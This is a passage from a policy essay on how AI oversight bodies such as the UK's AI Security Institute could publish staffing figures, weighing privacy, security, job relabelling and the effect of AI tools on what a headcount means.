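In a small team, detailed figures can identify people. If a table showed one lawyer with less than two years' experience, colleagues and developers would know who it was. The form reduces this risk by reporting experience and role separately, so nobody can look up the only lawyer's experience. A body could also hide small numbers, as GAO does with groups of ten or fewer. That threshold would be too strict for the AI Safety unit, because a unit of 38 could then show at most three role families. If only one number is hidden and the total is public, readers can find the hidden number by subtraction. Merging the smallest role families would protect people better.

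The British government already publishes much more about some of AISI's staff than this form would. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) recounts that AISI approached the civil service regulator in 2024 about recruiting specialists in heavy demand. The regulator must approve appointments outside the normal rules if the pay is high enough. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the 15 AISI appointees by name, with their job titles and the length of their terms. Privacy is still a reasonable concern for junior staff, who don't appear on such lists, but that is a reason to publish broad categories rather than nothing.

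Security is a stronger objection, particularly for AISI, which works closely with the intelligence agencies. A hostile state might like to know how many people in Britain study AI-assisted biological weapons, and a very low number could be as revealing as a high one. The form wouldn't give that number, because it groups biologists with psychologists and cybersecurity specialists and has no line for the risk each person works on. AISI's job board reveals more about its priorities, since it names teams for chemical and biological risks and for red teaming.

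Including some staff may be too sensitive even in a broad group. The Civil Service Commission leaves out appointees whose names the government has redacted for confidentiality, and states that it does so. An oversight body could do the same. Readers would then know that its totals were too low, but not by how much.

The hardest objection to answer is that publishing figures encourages managers to relabel jobs as technical. If ministers promised 150 technical staff, a manager could get closer to the target by counting programme managers as technical. AISI's managers already have other reasons to call a job technical. At level 4, the researcher advertised above would have a base salary of £42,495 and a technical allowance of at least £42,505, so calling the job technical at least doubles the pay. The label also lets AISI recruit from nearly anywhere in the world.

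Written definitions would make it harder to relabel staff. Publishing the headcount for every role family would also help, because relabelling managers as engineers would reduce the number of managers, though new hires could hide the fall in a growing body. An auditor could provide a better safeguard by checking a random sample of staff against the definitions each year. If a body changed a definition, it could publish that year's figures under both the old and new versions so that readers could separate hiring from reclassification.

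Pour Demain's target, reported by Lawfare, covers all supervisory staff, so calling more people technical would not help to meet it. Moving people into the enforcement units from elsewhere in the AI Office would help, even if they kept doing their old work. The lines on boundary and role families would make some of these moves visible, but only a check on what people actually do would catch them all.

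### AI tools and the value of a headcount

Software may also make headcount a weaker guide to how much work staff do. AISI's operations team has built several internal tools, including a chatbot that answers staff questions. AISI also wanted the deputy director it was recruiting in the spring to extend the use of AI among non-technical staff. If these tools save enough time, 200 people in 2026 could do as much as 250 did in 2025.

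The advertisement concerns operations, which affect oversight indirectly. Agents that ran model evaluations would matter more, because an engineer supervising several of them might do the work of a small team. The number of engineers would then be a poorer guide to how many models a body could test, and its computing budget would be a better one. People would still have to choose the tests and judge whether the results were sound, so the number of experienced evaluators would still be worth publishing. A body could add the number of evaluations it completed to the form, but a two-day check and a three-month study would each count as one.
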